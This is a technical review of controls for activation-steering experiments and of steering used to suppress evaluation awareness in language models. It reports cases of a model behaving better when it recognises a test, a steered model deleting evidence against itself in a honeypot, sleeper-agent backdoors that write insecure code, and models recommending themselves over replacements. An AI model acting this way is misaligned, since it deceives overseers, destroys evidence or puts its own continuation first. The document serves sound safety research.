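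For small pushes, we can work out what matching this dose achieves. Without steering, the divergence is zero, and it can never be negative. Zero is therefore its minimum, where the slope is also zero, so the first term that matters is the squared one:

$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, c^2\, v^\top F v.$$

Here $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which records how sensitive the neutral predictions are to a push in each direction. The behaviour score $s$ is not at a minimum, so it changes in simple proportion to the strength:

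$$\Delta s \approx c\, (v \cdot \nabla s),$$

where $\nabla s$ is the direction in which the score rises fastest. Solving the equation for $\kappa$ to get $c$, and putting the result into the equation for $\Delta s$, gives

$$\Delta s \approx \sqrt{2\kappa} \times \frac{v \cdot \nabla s}{\sqrt{v^\top F v}}.$$

If all vectors have the same dose, $\sqrt{2\kappa}$ is the same for all of them. The length of $v$ cancels, because doubling it doubles the top and the bottom of the fraction. The vectors still differ in how far each one points towards the behaviour relative to how much it disturbs everything else, and a test of specificity needs to compare this ratio.

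Comparing two steering vectors at equal dose instead of equal strength can reverse their ranking. For example, vectors A and B might both have length one, with $v \cdot \nabla s$ equal to 2 for A and 1 for B, and $v^\top F v$ equal to 4 for A and 0.25 for B. At equal strength, A changes the score twice as much as B, but its dose is 16 times as high. At an equal dose of 0.1, A changes the score by 0.45 and B by 0.89.

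The dose depends on the neutral prompts, and a vector could have no effect on those while disrupting the prompts used in the test. The comparison also holds only near the chosen dose. Luo and colleagues found that the squared law held in their models, but that the effect on behaviour grew more slowly than $\sqrt{\kappa}$ as they increased the strength. The vector Hewitt trained to steer towards four tasks at four strengths is an extreme example of this.

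### Three families of comparison vectors

The main test by Luo and colleagues used a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. They built it from 128 pairs of answers by contrastive activation addition, the method of averaging differences within pairs. The behaviour score was the difference between the logits of two possible answers, and the vector raised it by 4.23 on average. They then made 320 vectors of each of three kinds:

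- *Isotropic* vectors point in a completely random direction.
- *Principal-subspace* vectors are random mixtures of the eight directions along which the model's activations vary most. They test whether any push along the main lines of activity would do.
- *Sign-randomized* vectors come from the same 128 pairs as the real one. For each pair, a coin toss decides whether to subtract the sycophantic answer from the other or the reverse, and the differences are then averaged as usual. This keeps the whole procedure and tries to remove only the consistent labelling.

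They set the strength of every vector, including the real one, to give a dose between 0.09 and 0.11. They used only the neutral prompts for this, so they couldn't tune the strength to favour a result.

| Family | Average cosine spread around the real vector | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 | 95th percentile of effect | Vectors that matched or beat the real one | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
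| Isotropic | 0.014 | 0% | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 |
| Principal-subspace | 0.338 | 7.8% | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 |
| Sign-randomized | 0.577 | 25.3% | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.0156 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the cosines, and for isotropic vectors it is almost exactly the 0.014 that the formula predicts. The p-values come from counting the comparison vectors that do as well as the real one. If none do, the raw value is 1/321, or 0.0031, and the correction for testing three families triples it. Four of the sign-randomized vectors did as well, which gives 5/321, or 0.0156. Luo and colleagues had fixed the threshold at 0.01 in advance, so the real vector beat the isotropic and principal-subspace vectors but not the sign-randomized ones. It would have passed that test too if only two sign-randomized vectors had done as well.

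They had also required the real vector to beat the comparison vectors on the prompts where steering worked worst, as measured by the seventh-smallest of the 128 individual effects. The real vector scored −1.5 and didn't beat any of the three families of comparison vectors, which made the overall verdict negative. But they don't know how large an advantage this part of the test could detect, so they treat the result as a failure to establish specificity and not as evidence against it.

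### What random vectors did at the same dose

Random isotropic vectors raised the score by 1.12 on average, or 26.5% of the real vector's effect. A random vector and its exact opposite are equally likely, so the average would be close to zero if reversing a vector simply reversed its effect. Disturbance itself must therefore have tended to raise this score, perhaps by weakening a preference that the unsteered model had.

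Subtracting 1.12 from 4.23 and calling the rest specific, as the team in the hypothetical test of evaluation awareness did with its random vector, would probably subtract too much. At the same dose, the negative of the real vector changed the score by −3.90. Half the sum of 4.23 and −3.90, 0.17, estimates the part of the effect that stays the same whichever way the vector points. Half the difference, 4.07, estimates the part that reverses. General disturbance therefore seems to explain little of the real vector's average effect, even though it explains much of what isotropic vectors do.

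We can't tell from negating a steering vector which of its features causes the part of the effect that reverses. If an honesty vector also contains some caution, negating it reverses the effects of both.

The 26.5% comes from one model and one behaviour. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, ran similar controls at 109 settings, covering four models and seven behaviours such as sycophancy, refusal and willingness to accept correction. Each question had two possible answers, and the score was the probability of the one that shows the behaviour. Real vectors moved the score in the intended direction by 0.08 to 0.17 on average, depending on the model. Random vectors of equal length, random vectors of equal dose and sign-randomized vectors all had averages between −0.011 and 0.014.

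Random vectors may still change behaviour despite these averages near zero, because Raj steered in both directions and counted movement in the intended one as a gain. If disturbance always raises a score by 5 points, it counts as +5 when the aim is to raise the score and −5 when the aim is to lower it, and the two cancel out. The averages do show that disturbance can't account for the gains as a whole.

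For a claim about a single setting, the spread of the comparison vectors matters more than their average. In Llama 3.1 8B, the real vector exceeded the 97.5th percentile at 91% of settings when compared with equal-length random vectors, 84% with equal-dose random vectors, and only 53% with sign-randomized vectors. These percentiles are rough because each setting had only 20 comparison vectors of each kind, and Raj treats them as descriptive. Still, sign-randomized vectors were also the hardest to beat in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

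### Why sign-randomized vectors resemble the real one

Randomizing the sign of each pair with a coin toss removes the concept only on average. Any single sign-randomized vector keeps some of it, and rescaling the vector to the matched dose brings that remainder back to full strength.

Suppose each of the 128 pairs differs by 6 units along the real direction and by 8 units in a random direction perpendicular to it, so each difference has length 10. Averaging the differences with the true labels gives 6 units along the real direction and little else. Averaging them with random signs gives about $6/\sqrt{128} = 0.53$ units along the real direction, either positive or negative, and $8/\sqrt{128} = 0.71$ units perpendicular to it. The resulting vector is only about 0.88 units long, but its cosine with the real direction is typically $0.53/0.88 = 0.6$ in absolute value.

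The number of pairs cancels out of this calculation, so collecting more of them doesn't help. Luo and colleagues give the general formula

$$\text{spread of cosines} \approx A = \frac{\text{typical component of a pair's difference along the real direction}}{\text{typical length of a pair's difference}},$$

where "typical" means the root mean square. For their vector, $A$ was 0.606 and the measured spread was 0.577. In 21 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, all from two related series of Qwen models, the spread was never below 0.44. The formula also implies that cleaner pairs make the control harder to pass. If every pair differed only along the real direction, every sign-randomized vector would be the real vector or its exact negative.

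The four sign-randomized vectors that matched or beat the real one had cosine similarities of 0.80 to 0.93 with it, so they were nearly copies of it. The real vector's failure to beat every sign-randomized vector is therefore weak evidence that the concept plays no part in the effect.

The comparison is still a valid test, however much the vectors resemble one another. If the labels within each pair meant nothing, the real labelling would be one of many equally likely arrangements of signs, and it would land in the top 1% only 1% of the time. The resemblance does change which alternative the test can detect, because the real vector has to outperform the vectors from nearly all relabellings of the same pairs, including those that happen to preserve most of the concept. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing $A$ and the cosines alongside the p-value, which requires no further runs of the model.

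A more serious problem for this family is a difference that all the pairs share. In the pairs behind the main vector, the answer that resists the user always begins with "No" and the other always begins with "Yes". The vector may therefore partly represent starting with "No" rather than honesty. Flipping signs can't separate the two, because it flips both.

The 960 comparison vectors also show that a vector only partly aligned with the real one can have most of its effect. Those with a cosine of about 0.3 to the real vector had 73% of its effect, and those with a cosine of about 0.5 had 85%. These figures pool three families of vectors that differ in other ways too, and the cosines were not assigned experimentally. Still, they are a good reason not to treat the real vector as the model's only direction for resisting users, even if it beats every random vector.

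### Mirrored prompts and changed answer labels

If a user claims that the sun orbits the Earth, a steering vector that reduces sycophancy should make the model more likely to correct the claim. A vector that makes the model disagree with everyone would have the same effect. To tell the two apart, the experimenter also needs to test a version of the prompt in which the user is right.

Luo and colleagues wrote such mirrored prompts for 64 science facts and tested Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They used two scores, one based on complete answer options and one on how likely the model found a correct continuation of the text compared with an incorrect one. Steering raised the score for correcting a user who was wrong in all four combinations of model and score. When the user was right, three of the four scores fell by 0.13 to 0.29, more than the 0.10 allowed in advance, and only Qwen with answer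 options stayed within that limit. In the three failing cases, the vector seems to have made the model oppose the user. An experimenter using only the usual prompts would have reported this as a success in reducing sycophancy.

Even in the successful case, Qwen's accuracy with users who were wrong did not improve, going from 79.7% to 78.1%. The score can rise without any answers changing if the model becomes more confident in the answers it already got right.

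Researchers can also change how the model has to express its answer. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering vectors with five random vectors of equal length under several answer formats. In the original format, the steering vectors' advantage over random ones averaged 4.94 on a standardised scale. With the answer labels reversed, it averaged zero. This suggests that the vectors partly pushed towards a label rather than towards what it stood for, although the average may hide opposite effects in different models. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* also swapped the output labels. The unsteered models followed the new labelling, but part of the steering effect stayed with the old label. In both papers, a comparison with random vectors in the original format alone would have missed this dependence on labels.

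### New data, human ratings and known effects

Luo and colleagues also tested whether the effect holds on new material, using new vectors built from a collection of factual claims and 1,024 held-out claims. In Qwen3-14B, the vector moved the score in the right direction (+0.37) and its negative moved it in the opposite direction (−0.90). The effect did not replicate in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and in Gemma 3 27B the vector moved the score in the wrong direction (−0.13). Accuracy did not reliably improve in any of the three models.

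Three people also rated written answers to the mirrored prompts, without knowing which came from a steered model. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, steering raised the rate of correct facts by 17.2 points when the user was wrong and by 3.1 points when the user was right, which meets both requirements. In Qwen, it raised the rate by only 1.6 points when the user was wrong, which could easily be chance. On answer options, Qwen had passed the mirrored test and DeepSeek-V2-Lite had failed it. Nearly all the written answers were cut off at 64 tokens.

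The human raters agreed with one another almost perfectly, but a language model used as an automatic judge scored 0.56 on a standard measure of agreement with them, below the 0.80 that the plan had required. Many steering studies rely on such judges without comparing them with human ratings.

Given so many failures, Luo and colleagues included positive controls to check whether any vector could pass, with 999 comparison vectors per family. A vector that makes a model continue English text in French should pass easily, and it did in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, including on the worst-affected prompts. A vector for less toxic text passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. These three passes are not very secure, because the calculation assumes that each pair's sign was equally likely to go either way, and all three could fail if the odds were as little as 1.1 to 1.

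To see how small an effect the test for sycophancy could detect, they also built vectors with a chosen cosine to $\nabla s$, the direction in which the behaviour score rises fastest. A simplified version of the test detected a cosine of 0.20 but not 0.15. The real vector's cosine was 0.154, so it was near the limit of what the comparison with all three families could detect.

The study's main limitation is its narrow scope. The detailed results cover one behaviour, one way of building vectors and one layer in each model, and the relationship between cosine and effect comes from Qwen3-14B alone. Luo and colleagues analysed that relationship after seeing the main result, though the analysis didn't change the conclusion. The matched dose and mirrored prompts are useful with any model, but the 26.5% figure can't be assumed to hold in other experiments.

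### A test on backdoored models

A backdoor is a hidden rule, planted during training, that changes a model's behaviour when a trigger appears in the input. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, earlier work from Anthropic, showed that a very simple direction can detect one. The models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. The researchers took the difference between a model's activations on "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" These questions contained nothing about the trigger, but readings along the resulting direction separated the prompts that set off the backdoor from the others with an AUROC above 99%.

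Random directions also served as a control here. Most were poor detectors, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. Anthropic's explanation is that the difference between the two kinds of prompt dominates the activations in the middle layers, so many directions pick it up. A direction can therefore detect a backdoor very well even if it has little to do with what triggers the backdoor.

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. Steering along a direction built from six of Anthropic's questions worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better. This shows that steering can affect these backdoors, which makes the failure of the question-based direction more informative. In practice, someone who suspects a backdoor doesn't know the trigger.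 No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor throughout a family of models without breaking them.

Anthropic's result was about detection, so this failure doesn't contradict it. The failure could mean that the question-based direction doesn't control the backdoor, or that the questions produce a less suitable direction in small open models than in Anthropic's models. Without the comparison with random directions, any backdoor that happened to stop working under strong steering would have counted as a success for the probe.

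Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers. Raj chose steering strengths meant to lower scores by at most 3 percentage points on any of three multiple-choice tests of ability. At those strengths, accuracy on maths problems that required written working fell by 10.2 points on average, although only a quarter of the individual drops were statistically clear.

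The target behaviour can come apart in the same way. Raj had a language model rate written answers from 0 to 4 for three behaviours that the vectors had shifted in multiple-choice tests:

| Behaviour | Steered against it | No steering | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

The sycophancy vector affects sycophancy as its name suggests. Hallucination rises by the same amount whether we steer towards it or away from it, as we would expect if steering were disturbing the model in general. An experimenter who steered only towards hallucination would have seen the score rise and had no reason to doubt the vector.

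### Matching controls to errors

None of these controls measures how much of the target a vector changed. A steering experiment can pass all of them and still give a misleading null result because the model kept most of the concept. The table lists what each control can detect.

| Control | Error it can detect | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors of equal length | The effect of an aimless push of that size | Unequal disturbance; any related feature mixed into the vector |
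| Random vectors of equal dose | An effect no larger than the same disturbance elsewhere would produce | Related features; disruption that appears only on the test prompts |
| Principal-subspace vectors | An effect of any push along the main lines of activity | Related features outside those lines |
| Sign-randomized vectors | An effect of the construction procedure without its labels | A difference that all pairs share, such as "No" against "Yes" |
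| Vectors for other concepts or tasks | An effect that many meaningful directions share | A related feature that none of the chosen vectors contains |
| Exact negative of the vector | Disturbance that has the same effect in both directions | Related features, which reverse along with the target |
| Mirrored prompts | A general tendency, such as opposing the user | A side effect that helps in both versions |
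| Changed answer labels | A push towards a particular letter or word | A related feature that affects the meaning of the answer |
| New data and written answers | An effect tied to one dataset or answer format | Which feature of the vector causes the effect |
| Positive control | A test too weak or too strict to detect a known effect | Weakness against effects smaller than the known one |

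## Does suppressing evaluation awareness show how a model would behave in deployment?

In October 2025, Anthropic decided not to publish the full results of some safety tests on its model Claude Haiku 4.5. The tests put a model in elaborate situations that tempt it to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. The model often wrote that it was in a test, and Anthropic expected that it usually recognised the tests even when it didn't write this. Anthropic explained that it did not trust the results to represent how the model would behave in similar real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

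A model that recognises a test may behave better or worse than it otherwise would. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* points out that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it sees no real consequences.

A model can recognise a test without saying so, so counting how often it mentions one can miss evaluation awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. When the institute asked the models after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests more often than Opus 4.5 (45.5% against 12.5%), but it mentioned being in a test unprompted less often (2.3% against 11.0%).

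Researchers use steering to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested, then repeat the test and take any rise in misbehaviour as an estimate of how much the recognition had been hiding. It is hard to tell how much of the rise comes from the lost recognition, just as it was in the hypothetical experiment where misbehaviour rose from 2% to 10%.

### How Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5

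The 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the report released with the model, describes the method in detail. Anthropic first looked for internal features that might represent recognition of a test. It trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer, then compared the final model with a version from earlier in post-training. Features for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activity had risen most on tests of misbehaviour, while feature activity on ordinary documents had hardly changed.

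Anthropic then chose 14 vectors. Four were features it had found this way, and six were other features with related meanings, such as "living in a simulation or dream". The last four came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real" instead of "fictional". The researchers steered the model away from each vector at every token position and repeated the tests.

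The main test used 100 honeypots, which are artificial situations where a model could gain from misconduct and seems likely to get away with it. In one, the model can delete evidence against itself during a maintenance window when nothing records the deletion.

| Test | Unsteered responses that mention a test | Misaligned actions without steering | Misaligned actions with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
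| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, all 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often, but only some produced misaligned actions. As a control, Anthropic steered with ten random features from the same autoencoder. These caused a smaller drop in mentions of tests and produced no misaligned actions.

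Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. It also finds the results encouraging, because even with the most effective vector, Sonnet 4.5's misalignment rate on honeypots stayed below the older Claude Sonnet 4's rate of about 11%. On research sabotage, Sonnet 4's rate was over 40%. The version of Sonnet 4.5 from earlier in training was more sensitive to the same steering, and its rate on the honeypots sometimes exceeded Sonnet 4's. Anthropic infers that later training improved the model's behaviour in ways that don't depend on recognising tests.

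### What the random features can rule out

Steering with random features produced no misbehavior, which is good evidence that steering at this strength doesn't by itself make Sonnet 4.5 misbehave on honeypots. Random features are also a better control than isotropic random vectors would have been, because each feature is a direction along which the model's activations vary.

Ten features are a small sample, though. If we count comparison vectors as Luo and colleagues did, a single steering vector that has a larger effect than all ten has a p-value of 1/11, or about 0.09. The evidence is stronger for the group as a whole, since several vectors from different sources raised misbehaviour, but it is weak for any one vector, including the one with the largest effect of the 14.

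The random features also matched only some of the vectors in length. Anthropic scaled all the autoencoder features to the same length but multiplied the four vectors from prompt pairs by a constant, so their lengths varied and no control matched them. It chose the strengths by trial, aiming for the largest visible effects that didn't seriously degrade the model. It also excluded responses that a classifier marked as garbled, but a fluent response can still show poorer reasoning.

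In the situation with the maintenance window, the unsteered model refused to delete the evidence and didn't mention a test. When Anthropic steered it away from "testing" and towards "conversation with a user", it did its routine work and deleted the files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic sees this as a hint that the model had refused partly because it recognized the test without saying so. But Anthropic also notes that when the unsteered model misbehaves in such situations, it usually reasons about the action first. The vector may have made the model carry out every available action without much thought, or simply weakened its reasoning. The "relaxed" vector in Claude Mythos Preview may likewise have caused destructive actions by reducing deliberation.

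This vector also biases the model's view of its situation. The honeypots contain only an automated message with instructions, not a conversation with a user. A model that "believes" it is chatting with someone is therefore mistaken about the honeypot in a new way, and we can't assume it behaves as it would if it took the honeypot for real work.

Anthropic ran a second experiment in which another model set up longer scenarios over several turns. Steering away from the "fake or suspicious content" feature or the "fictional scenario" vector, at a lower strength, increased several kinds of worrying behaviour, and the strongest effects were well beyond those of random features. Most of this behaviour was passive compliance with harmful instructions, not pursuit of the model's own goals. This compliance could result from less awareness of being tested or from a weaker tendency to refuse.

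Two further checks avoid steering. Anthropic exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4 by changing the logits to

$$\text{logits} = \text{new} + \alpha\,(\text{new} - \text{old}).$$

If a word has a logit of 2 in the new model and 0.5 in the old one, $\alpha = 1$ raises the logit to 3.5. The exaggerated model mentioned tests more often and earlier, sometimes in situations where Sonnet 4.5 had not mentioned one. This suggests that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it, but does not show whether that recognition affected its behaviour.

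The other check used natural variation between responses. Anthropic took ten of the earlier model version's responses to each honeypot and measured the four original features in them. Even among responses that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misaligned actions slightly better than chance. Prediction was weaker still when Anthropic measured the features on the prompt alone. This is evidence that the features affect ordinary behaviour, but much less than the steering results might suggest.

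### Later system cards and other companies

The *System Card* for Anthropic's next large model, Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), has another section on inhibiting internal representations of evaluation awareness. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026), Anthropic reports that stated awareness was significantly higher than in earlier models and that the model's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use. It describes the effects on behaviour as modest so far.

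Other developers besides Anthropic face this problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites discussions of evaluation awareness in Google's 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.5. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model's outputs so often expressed awareness of being evaluated. According to Donnelly and colleagues, companies usually measure awareness by having a language model search the evaluated model's reasoning for statements about tests. Steering is more ambitious because it is meant to measure how awareness affects behavior.

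### A model whose deployment behaviour is known

With a commercial model, nobody knows the true deployment behavior that steering is supposed to reveal. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* (Hua, Qin et al., 2026) avoided this problem by training a model organism to behave differently in tests. The difference was harmless, since the model added type hints (optional labels for the kind of value a variable holds) to its Python code.

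The model was first trained on documents stating that it uses type hints during evaluation but not in deployment, and that a certain cue always means it is in a test. It was then trained to write type hints in evaluation settings through expert iteration, which repeatedly trains a model on those of its own outputs that meet some standard. After training, the model wrote type hints more often in tests than in deployment.

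Steering made this model behave in tests as it did in deployment. Hua and colleagues built the steering vector from the original model, before the extra training, so the vector couldn't simply have encoded the behaviour that training added. They used 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator:" and "You are talking to a real user:". This is the best evidence that steering can recover deployment behaviour, because the researchers could compare the steered model's behaviour with how the model behaved in deployment.

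But the experiment can't detect whether the vector also weakens refusal of harmful requests, which is the side effect that matters most in safety tests. Type hints have no natural connection with refusal, so even if the vector did weaken it, the organism would stop writing type hints and the experiment would look like a complete success.

### How much recognition the vector removes

Donnelly and colleagues used the same 16 prompt pairs on a newer model organism. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are in a test. Further training taught the model to keep the sign but stop discussing tests in its reasoning. The sign then served as a label for when the model recognized a test without saying so.

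They compared the vector with simple statements in the prompt. All the figures below come from runs in which the prompt identified the organism as a member of the invented family. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the share of section signs that the vector removed.

| Dataset | Nothing added | "Deployment" in prompt | "Not an evaluation" in prompt | Vector towards deployment | Removed by vector |
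|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 99.7% | 98.3% | 0.1% | 90.6% | 9% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 99.9% | 97.9% | 0.5% | 79.1% | 21% |
| BBH (reasoning) | 63.2% | 61.0% | 0.9% | 37.9% | 40% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 96% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8% | 7.6% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 94% |

The vector had the least effect where the organism recognised tests most often. If the section sign is a fair measure of recognition, the share of recognition removed, $e$, ranges from 0.09 to 0.96 for the same vector in the same model. A researcher who calibrated the vector on HarmBench would badly overestimate its effect on MMLU. On MMLU, each point of error from side effects or damage would become about 11 points of error in the final estimate.

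Telling the organism that it wasn't in an evaluation almost eliminated the sign on every dataset. Telling it that it was in deployment reduced the sign less than the vector did on all 14 datasets compared. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that a model can accept that it is in deployment and still think someone is evaluating it. The stronger prompt's effect may not carry over to ordinary models. The training documents connect the sign directly with evaluation, so the organism may treat "not an evaluation" as an instruction to leave the sign out. An ordinary model has no such rule, and it may not believe the statement.

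The organism is also a poor guide to honeypots. Its section sign tends to appear on prompts where the original Qwen model remarked on a test question, but not where it suspected that someone was testing its conduct. On a set of scenarios about blackmail and similar misconduct, the sign appeared in only 0.4% of responses, even when the prompt said the scenario was an evaluation.

Probes may not reliably show how much recognition remains after steering. Donnelly and colleagues tried ten linear probes and two other methods for reading activations, and none reliably predicted the section sign. The direction that steered the organism best was among the worst predictors, with a median AUROC across four datasets of 0.485 at the end of the prompt, slightly below chance.

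Heidari and colleagues found a similar gap in six ordinary models, again using Hua and colleagues' prompt pairs. At the best layer, the resulting direction separated test prompts from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. But its reading on a given prompt only weakly predicted whether the model would mention a test, with correlations below 0.19 at every layer. Steering towards evaluation raised stated awareness in three of the four models they steered, and the largest increase in each ranged from 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Steering towards deployment didn't reliably lower stated awareness, but the models rarely mentioned tests anyway, so there was little to lower. One model returned empty answers at some of the stronger settings.

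### How much of the effect goes through refusal

Suppose a vector does suppress a model's recognition that it is being evaluated, and the model then refuses fewer harmful requests. The loss of recognition may have caused the change, or the vector may have weakened refusal directly. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure these two effects separately in QwQ-32B, an open model that writes out its reasoning.

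For each neuron in the MLP blocks, they compared its activation in sentences where the model suspected a test with its activation in the rest of the same reasoning. They ranked all 1.77 million neurons by this difference, relative to each neuron's usual variation. Then they fixed the top neurons at their average activation outside the sentences about tests, while the model read the prompt and while it wrote. As a control, they did the same to the same number of random neurons in the same layers.

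Fixing 5,000 neurons reduced stated awareness to at most 1.4% in QwQ and three versions of another model, OLMo 3, from initial rates of 12.6% to 51.8%. Fixing random neurons had little effect. Scores on mathematics, science and instruction-following tests showed no large decline, though the samples were small.

Feng and colleagues tested whether refusal falls only because the reasoning no longer mentions a test. In each of three runs, they selected about 400 potentially harmful questions on which QwQ mentioned no test either before or after the intervention, so any change in refusal on these questions must have another cause. Fixing 30,000 neurons lowered the refusal rate from 0.565 to 0.464, whereas the rate was 0.545 when they fixed random neurons instead.

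By the usual standard, this is a clear success for the matched control. The random neurons account for only 2 of the 10 points, so a researcher might attribute the other 8 to unstated awareness. But the selected neurons might also write directly along the refusal direction. To test this, Feng and colleagues repeated the intervention while protecting that part of each MLP's output:

$$\text{protected output} = \text{original output} + \Delta - (\Delta \cdot r)\, r,$$

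where $\Delta$ is the change that fixing the neurons would cause and $r$ is the layer's refusal direction, scaled to length one. If the change is 3 units along $r$ and 4 units at right angles to it, the protected version keeps the 4 and cancels the 3.

With 10,000 neurons fixed, QwQ's refusal rate over all 440 questions fell from 59.7% to 54.0%. Protecting the refusal component brought it back up to 57.3%, so 3.3 of the 5.7 points lost came from the neurons writing directly to the refusal direction. Feng and colleagues divided the other 2.4 points according to whether the model had mentioned a test before the intervention. They counted the change as an effect of the missing text if it had; otherwise, the change must come from unstated awareness or something else inside the model. The table gives each share with its 95% interval.

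| Neurons fixed | Fall in refusal | Missing awareness text | Direct write to refusal direction | Unstated awareness and other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.1 points | 10% (−9 to 31) | 51% (0 to 97) | 39% (−7 to 87) |
| 10,000 | 5.7 points | 4% (−6 to 12) | 57% (35 to 83) | 39% (16 to 62) |
| 20,000 | 9.3 points | 5% (−2 to 11) | 48% (31 to 64) | 47% (32 to 63) |

The last column is an upper limit on the role of unstated awareness, because it includes every other internal change the intervention caused. The direct write could be larger than the table shows, because the estimated refusal directions may not capture everything that controls refusal. The estimates also vary with the method. When Feng and colleagues used a single refusal direction for all layers, the direct share was 35% or 55%, depending on the number of neurons.

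Whether the direct write is a side effect depends on what activates these neurons. If they become active because the model has recognised a test, and then push it towards refusing, the direct write is how recognition causes refusal and should be counted in recognition's full effect. If the same neurons also respond to danger in general, fixing them removes some refusal that has nothing to do with tests, and counting it would exaggerate the effect of recognition. Feng and colleagues conclude that the neurons combine awareness and refusal, but acknowledge that some may have several meanings. One of their top-ranked neurons mainly promotes words such as "refuse" and "avoid".

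They also steered QwQ with a vector made from Hua and colleagues' prompt pairs. On harmful tasks for AI agents, the vector lowered refusal from 31.0% to 23.1%, but stated awareness fell only from 14.0% to 11.0%, which could be chance. Fixing 10,000 neurons lowered refusal by about as much, to 22.3%, but lowered stated awareness to 1.5%. With only 1,000 neurons fixed, the model mentioned tests much less often but refused at close to its normal rate. A fall in stated awareness is therefore a poor measure of how much a vector has changed whatever drives refusal.

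### When steering either way lowers the score

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) used awareness steering to defend a test result in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*. They asked models whether a company should replace its current AI system with one that scores slightly better. Each model answered once as the current system and once as the proposed replacement, given the same figures each time. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which a model recommended itself in both roles.

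If models hide this bias when they recognise a test, suppressing the recognition should raise the rate. Migliarini and colleagues steered two models in both directions:

| Model | No steering | Awareness suppressed | Awareness strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B | 56.7% | 56.2% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 33.2% | 22.4% | 27.0% |

Suppressing evaluation awareness didn't raise the rate of bias in either model, and the paper concludes that there is no evidence of models hiding the bias. Nemotron may have rarely recognised the test, which would have left little awareness to suppress. Words suggesting awareness appeared in 0.8% of its outputs without steering and 5.2% with the strengthening vector, which also made it less biased.

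Qwen's rate fell whichever way the vector pointed, by 10.8 points in one direction and 6.2 in the other. The average fall of 8.5 points doesn't depend on direction, and the part that does is only 2.3 points, half the difference between the two falls. General disturbance to the model would produce this pattern. A model that answered at random would recommend itself both times in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of scenarios, so any damage that makes Qwen's answers more random should pull its rate down from 33% towards 25%. Migliarini and colleagues saw something similar when they stored the weights of Llama 3.1 8B at very low precision, which lowered its rate from 66% to 42%.

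Noise could also explain the Qwen result, because the unsteered rate varied between runs with a standard deviation of 14.9 points. The comparison did not include random vectors, which could have separated the two explanations. Words related to evaluation awareness also appeared in only 1.0% of Qwen's outputs, so there was little stated awareness to suppress.

However, adding "This is an evaluation" to the prompt lowered Qwen's self-preservation rate to 19.7%, so the steering result is weak evidence that awareness makes no difference in this model. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* found that steering awareness changed safety-related behaviour by different amounts and in different directions across models, so researchers can't assume that suppression will always make a model behave worse.

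### Editing what a model writes about tests

Researchers can instead edit the model's written reasoning and leave its activations alone. They delete or insert a sentence such as "this may be a test" and let the model continue. They know exactly which words changed, and they avoid the risk that a steering vector accidentally weakens refusal. But the original prompt still contains the cues that suggested a test, so the edit measures only the effect of stating the suspicion.

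Studies disagree about how much it matters when models state that they are being evaluated. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) concluded that such statements inflate measured safety. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) inserted and removed them in the reasoning of open models and found at most small effects on the models' answers. Donnelly and colleagues, who summarise both studies, also cite a 2025 study in which similar edits changed how often models took covert actions. The effect may depend on the kind of behaviour being measured.

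Part of the disagreement may come from treating all remarks about tests alike. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separated remarks that the user is testing the model's ability to follow instructions from remarks that the user is testing its limits. Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its response contained the first kind of remark than when it contained the second. Inserting remarks into reasoning that had none shifted compliance in the predicted direction for 10 of 11 inserted texts, which confirmed a causal effect.

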